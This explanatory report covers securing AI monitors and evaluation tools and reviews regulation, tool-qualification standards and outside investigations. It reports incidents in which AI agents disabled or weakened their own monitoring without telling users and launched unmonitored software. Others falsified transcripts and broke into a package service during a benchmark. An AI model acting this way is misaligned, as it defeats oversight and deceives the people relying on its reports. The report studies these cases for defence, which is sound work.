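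OpenAI says both agents considered keeping the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) mentions one hypothesis, "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the task. OpenAI is also investigating whether its models have a specific tendency to evade monitoring. It says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

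The known facts fit both hypotheses. Each agent had an instruction it could misread as permission, which suggests excessive zeal. But each had also encountered a clear reason to keep the monitoring, which it then weakened without telling the user.

OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activations. A paired evaluation could, for example, test whether agents remove a monitor more often than an equally inconvenient component unrelated to safety. If they remove the monitor much more often, that would suggest they are evading monitoring.

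Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Monitoring still covered the agents themselves but not the software they launched.

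### Protecting a monitor from the system it watches

The October incidents were possible because the agents could edit parts of their own oversight. An agent that writes code doesn't normally need to change the monitor's settings, the list of people who receive alerts or the test that checks for monitoring. Developers can put these under a separate account that the agent cannot use. The system that launches new software can also attach the monitor automatically, so that agents don't have to include it. These measures work whether an agent is evasive or merely overzealous, so they are the best first step while the cause remains unknown.

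Some changes to a monitor are legitimate, and a second person should approve them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize changes to deployed models, training data and the filters that screen it, and the same rule suits monitors. The approval system should record the decision, because an agent's own log is poor evidence of approval. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the server that grants permissions has no record of an approval.

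OpenAI uses an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal work with Codex. Help Net Security reports that the company already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures, and has now given it specific instructions about monitoring. An automated reviewer can check far more changes than people can, but it may miss kinds of changes its instructions don't cover. Changes to monitors should be rare enough for a person to review them too.

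Storing records outside the machine where an agent runs protects them if the agent later gains control of that machine. The harness sends each entry, as soon as it is written, to a store that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. An attacker may still stop the harness from sending entries, so the store should raise an alarm when they stop arriving.

Test alerts show whether a monitor still works. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in training data to check whether the filters catch them. Developers can test a monitor in the same way by giving it a harmless imitation of a dangerous transcript. The test should end only when a person confirms receiving the alert. In the October 3 case, the monitor was still recording findings, so checking its records would not have revealed the fault. Testing every six hours would limit such a fault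 to six hours plus the time staff take to respond. The samples should vary, or an attacker could make the monitor respond only to the test.

Finally, an agent can be made to stop when its monitor stops. OpenAI plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. The plan would also cover software launched without a monitor, if the system keeps its own list of what is running.

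### Privacy, delay and availability

A detailed record can contain customers' messages, private code and passwords, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. But investigators need detail, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools so they can provide them on request. *Agent Flight Recorder* tries to meet both needs by encrypting the content of each event and letting the operator reveal events individually. Zhao suggests limiting a second record to the fields an auditor needs. For the email claim, the time, sender, recipient and a hash of the attachment would be enough for most checks.

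Permanent storage also makes it harder to delete a customer's data. One solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion. If the hash chain covers the encrypted text, auditors can still verify the chain afterwards.

Logging need not slow an agent down much. *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a millisecond per event. Having a model review each action takes longer. If each review takes two seconds and an agent makes 500 tool calls, the reviews add about 17 minutes. Developers can reduce this delay by reviewing only risky calls before they run and the rest afterwards, but a harmful call they had classed as low-risk would then run before it was reviewed. Reviews also use computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring.

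Stopping the agents whenever the monitor fails causes the most downtime. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours), and the agents would be idle for all of that time. A backup monitor reduces the lost time only if the same fault doesn't disable both. Stopping on failure also lets an attacker who can crash the monitor shut down the service.

This drawback is acceptable for agents that can change important systems or reach the open internet, because they can do serious damage within hours. For a customer service chatbot, a developer could instead switch off the tools that issue refunds or change accounts and let the chatbot keep answering questions. Letting an agent continue with all its permissions would be the worst choice, because the monitor would fail open, like a grader whose crashes count as passes.

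## Who is responsible for the security of evaluation tools

The parts of an evaluation usually come from several organizations, many of which have no contract with one another. Each may assume that somebody else has checked a weak point.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved at least five parties. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym have no solution using the assigned vulnerability, which was a mistake by the team that built it. JFrog maintained the package service that the agents broke into. OpenAI combined ExploitGym with the package service, gave many workloads the same login and switched off its classifiers. The agents also used a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, although they did not compromise Modal's own systems. Hugging Face kept secrets on machines that processed strangers' datasets.

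OpenAI had the most control because it chose the parts and could stop the test. Whoever assembles and runs an evaluation should therefore be responsible for the security of the whole evaluation, with suppliers responsible for the parts they control.

| Party | What it should answer for | Where a gap arises |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maintainer | Safe default settings, signed releases and repairs | It may be a volunteer who offers no warranty |
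| Benchmark author | Solvable tasks, protected answers and a sound grader | Work often stops once the paper is out |
| Developer | The model it submits and any test it runs itself | It benefits from a good result |
| Outside evaluator | Its harness, its keys and the accuracy of its report | It depends on the developer for access |
| Cloud host | Separation between customers and secure hardware | It leaves the sandbox settings to the customer |
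| Regulator | Clear duties and checks on compliance | Few rules mention evaluation software |

Even for a single setting, it can be unclear whether benchmark authors or evaluators are responsible. CAISI found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred set-up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* asks benchmark authors to specify which tools and access an agent should have. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cybersecurity tests to package installation and approved sites.

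### What current rules require

US guidance is voluntary. The draft NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice. CAISI gives more specific advice, such as preventing agents from editing files used in scoring, adding checks the agent doesn't know about and enforcing every rule in the prompt. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators, but it leaves agent tests and sandbox settings to other documents, including the NIST draft.

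Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing assessments, but it covers measurement rather than the security of the testing software. In its voluntary testing programme, NIST itself supplies the infrastructure, blind data and scoring, according to Defense One (2026). The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet cover the agent tests where most of the security problems arise.

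Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack, but the article sets no security requirements for the evaluation tools. Article 31 requires notified bodies, the organizations that certify some high-risk AI systems, to meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", but most outside evaluators of frontier models are not notified bodies.

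These providers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and the European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to be internally valid, relevant to real conditions and reproducible, and to minimize deception by the model. A compromised grader would make a test invalid, so the code covers grader security indirectly.

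The chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), does not apply Appendix 3 to the lighter tests that developers run between full assessments. It also encourages companies to share evaluation infrastructure, which saves work but means that one flaw could distort several companies' results.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organization ETSI, sets out 13 principles, which include securing infrastructure and the supply chain, testing systems and monitoring their behaviour. An earlier ETSI specification with the same principles, TS 104 223, also requires developers to use dedicated development environments and publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. But EN 304 223 is not designed for academics who build and test AI systems only for research, and many benchmark authors are academics.

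Sandbox software may soon face stricter rules in the EU. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026) is a draft standard for hypervisors and the software that runs containers. It supports the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. The act largely exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to an evaluation harness that volunteers maintain.

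The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories. It requires them to act impartially, and to validate the software that handles their results and protect it from tampering. ISO/IEC 27001 covers an organization's information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers its management of AI, including records of the tools it uses.

| Document | Does it bind? | Status in December 2026 |
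|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Public draft; comments closed on March 31 |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | No | Public draft; comments closed on October 6 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No; following it is not conclusive proof of compliance | Final version published in July 2025 |
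| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not by itself | Adopted in December 2025; national deadline was September 30, 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 635 (virtual machines and containers) | Not by itself | Interim draft published in April 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for most commercial digital products | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 17025, 27001 and 42001 | Only if a law or contract requires them | Published |

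A company could follow most of these documents and still use a grader that an agent can edit, because the binding ones set general duties and the detailed advice is voluntary.

### How aviation and car makers qualify their tools

Aircraft and car manufacturers also rely on software to check other software. If a testing tool misses a bug, the bug may end up in an aircraft. Engineers therefore have to show that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose, a process called tool qualification.

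In aviation, the software standard DO-178C determines how much evidence a tool needs, and DO-330 explains how to provide it. A company must qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. The required tool qualification level, of which TQL-1 is the strictest, depends on the tool's role and on how much harm a failure of the aircraft software could cause. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of level D software would have minor effects.

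| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and its result justifies skipping other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only performs its own check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI grader is a checking tool, so it belongs in the last row, but it moves to the middle one if a developer uses a passing score as a reason to skip a human review. DO-330 also divides the work between the tool's user, who specifies what the tool must do in the project, and the tool's developer, who shows that the tool meets its own requirements. The company seeking certification remains responsible to the regulator. AI evaluators could adopt this division even without a formal qualification scheme.

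The car standard, ISO 26262-8, gives more weight to the checks around a tool. The user first decides whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. The tool impact is TI2 if it could and TI1 if it could not. The user then rates tool error detection, which is the confidence that something else in the process will prevent or catch the malfunction, as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

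| | TD1: high | TD2: medium | TD3: lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. The user can qualify a tool at the other levels through experience with it, an assessment of how its supplier developed it, validation tests, or development under a safety standard. When a TCL3 tool is used for the most dangerous functions, the standard favours validation tests and development under a safety standard over the other two methods.

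### Applying the car standard to a grader

In the hypothetical chatbot test described earlier, 40 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, and the developer would release the chatbot if the grader missed just 11 of them. The grader's impact is therefore TI2.

If nobody checks the grader's verdicts, detection is rated TD3 and the grader needs the highest confidence level, TCL3. If people reread 100 randomly chosen replies, the sample has about a 31% chance of containing none of the 11 harmful replies the grader missed. That might count as TD2, which gives TCL2. With 300 replies, the chance falls to about 2%, which makes a reasonable case for TD1 and TCL1. ISO 26262-8 sets no numerical thresholds, so these ratings are judgements. They also assume that readers recognize every harmful reply and that the developer investigates even a single miss.

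The grader is the same in all three cases. Rereading another 200 replies may be much easier than proving that a language model grades reliably.

The analogy is weakest when somebody is trying to deceive the grader. ISO 26262-8 covers malfunctions, and a faulty compiler doesn't search for errors that its inspectors will miss. An agent may search for such errors, or write a reply that misleads both the grader and the human reader. A detection rate measured on honest answers can therefore overstate how often the grader would catch errors during an attack.

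Qualification also applies only to a specific version of a tool, with specific settings and for a specific use. The provider of a rented judge model may update it without telling the tester. Even if the judge stays the same, each new system it evaluates may write answers unlike those used to validate the judge. Past experience is then poor evidence that the judge will grade reliably, as with the judge that agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted a single colon as a correct answer.

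A compiler's output can also be compared with a precise definition of the programming language. But people may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so a judge model's validation tests depend on disputed labels. The car standard is still useful for deciding how much checking a grader needs, but a high confidence level does not show that the grader is safe from attack.

### The dispute over outside access

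Outside evaluators want to see more than a model's replies. Tlaie and Farrell argue that a developer's internal reviewers have a conflict of interest, and that testing replies alone cannot cover every situation in which people will use a model. An evaluator with permission to retrain a copy, for example, can check whether a little further training removes the safeguards.

Deeper access also gives more people a chance to steal or leak the weights, training methods and customer data. Attackers have already stolen a model key from METR and tried to enter its systems. Tlaie and Farrell propose secure enclaves, confidentiality agreements and national authorities that accredit evaluators. They accept that there are too few qualified evaluators today and suggest starting with frontier models and high-stakes uses instead of waiting.

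During the drafting of the EU code, an industry submission argued that external testing should remain voluntary because the AI Act allows internal testing. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final code nevertheless requires independent external evaluation. Appendix 3.5 exempts a model that is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, and a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. As long as qualified evaluators remain scarce, the second exemption could weaken the rule considerably.

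### The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation

METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much an outsider can learn when the developer cooperates, and how much the developer can still control. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, and the investigators interviewed nine researchers.

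The return visits led the investigators to revise and expand their findings substantially, which suggests that a two-day investigation would have given a much less reliable account. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for use of the main message board.

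The agreement covered the period from June 26 to July 13 and seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they cooperated, and what role the test played. It excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators also could not assess how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

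The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request data from the company.

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

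Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that a company with the power to redact a report should not call it independent. Some pointed out that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not examine the earlier events. One proposal was a law requiring outside investigations after serious incidents, with access and editorial independence like those of US air-accident investigators.

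The investigators acknowledged some of this pressure. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions. They also said that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the redactions they had noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access for their analysis.

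The report is credible about what the agents did because it describes its limits and includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as agents falsifying their transcripts. It does not independently support OpenAI's claims about its repairs, which matter more to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's next test. Investigators would be in a stronger position if companies agreed to the scope, data access and redaction rules before an incident.

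Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. The Commission can use this power when a company's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. However, the power applies to models and their providers, so it may not cover the maintainer of a faulty evaluation harness.

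### Reporting flaws in evaluation tools

Software companies have an established process for handling vulnerabilities, described in ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the maintainer confirms and repairs it, and they publish the details once users can protect themselves. At a workshop summarized by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, speakers from the US cybersecurity agency and Carnegie Mellon University argued for treating AI vulnerabilities much the same way. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

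The process is harder to apply to evaluation tools because fixing a flaw does not correct the scores it has already affected. Benchmark authors should also publish a new version number, list the affected tasks and regrade old submissions where possible. CAISI mentions that SWE-bench's public transcripts let people check earlier leaderboard entries after someone found answers in the version history.

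Publishing a full exploit can also teach future models how to cheat. The researcher can give the maintainer a working example and publish only the design flaw, the affected versions and the fix. If the maintainer does not respond, the researcher may have to publish anyway, because evaluators would otherwise keep relying on false scores.

It can be unclear where to report a flaw in an evaluation tool. A bug that lets an agent take over the host machine is clearly a security vulnerability, but a judge model that passes empty answers may look like an ordinary quality problem, even if a developer uses it to decide whether to release a model. Maintainers could avoid this confusion by accepting security reports about any flaw that lets someone change a score without doing the task.

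The same distinction affects legal protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith research into security flaws, but companies can still sue. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that laws also need to protect research into other AI problems, such as bias and harmful replies. The auditor Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

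Companies that sign the EU code of practice promise, under Measure 3.5, not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data. The companies also may not normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The promise covers only evaluators whom a company has given access to its model, so it does not protect a student who finds a flaw in somebody else's benchmark. Maintainers and benchmark authors therefore need to make a similar promise in their own disclosure policies.
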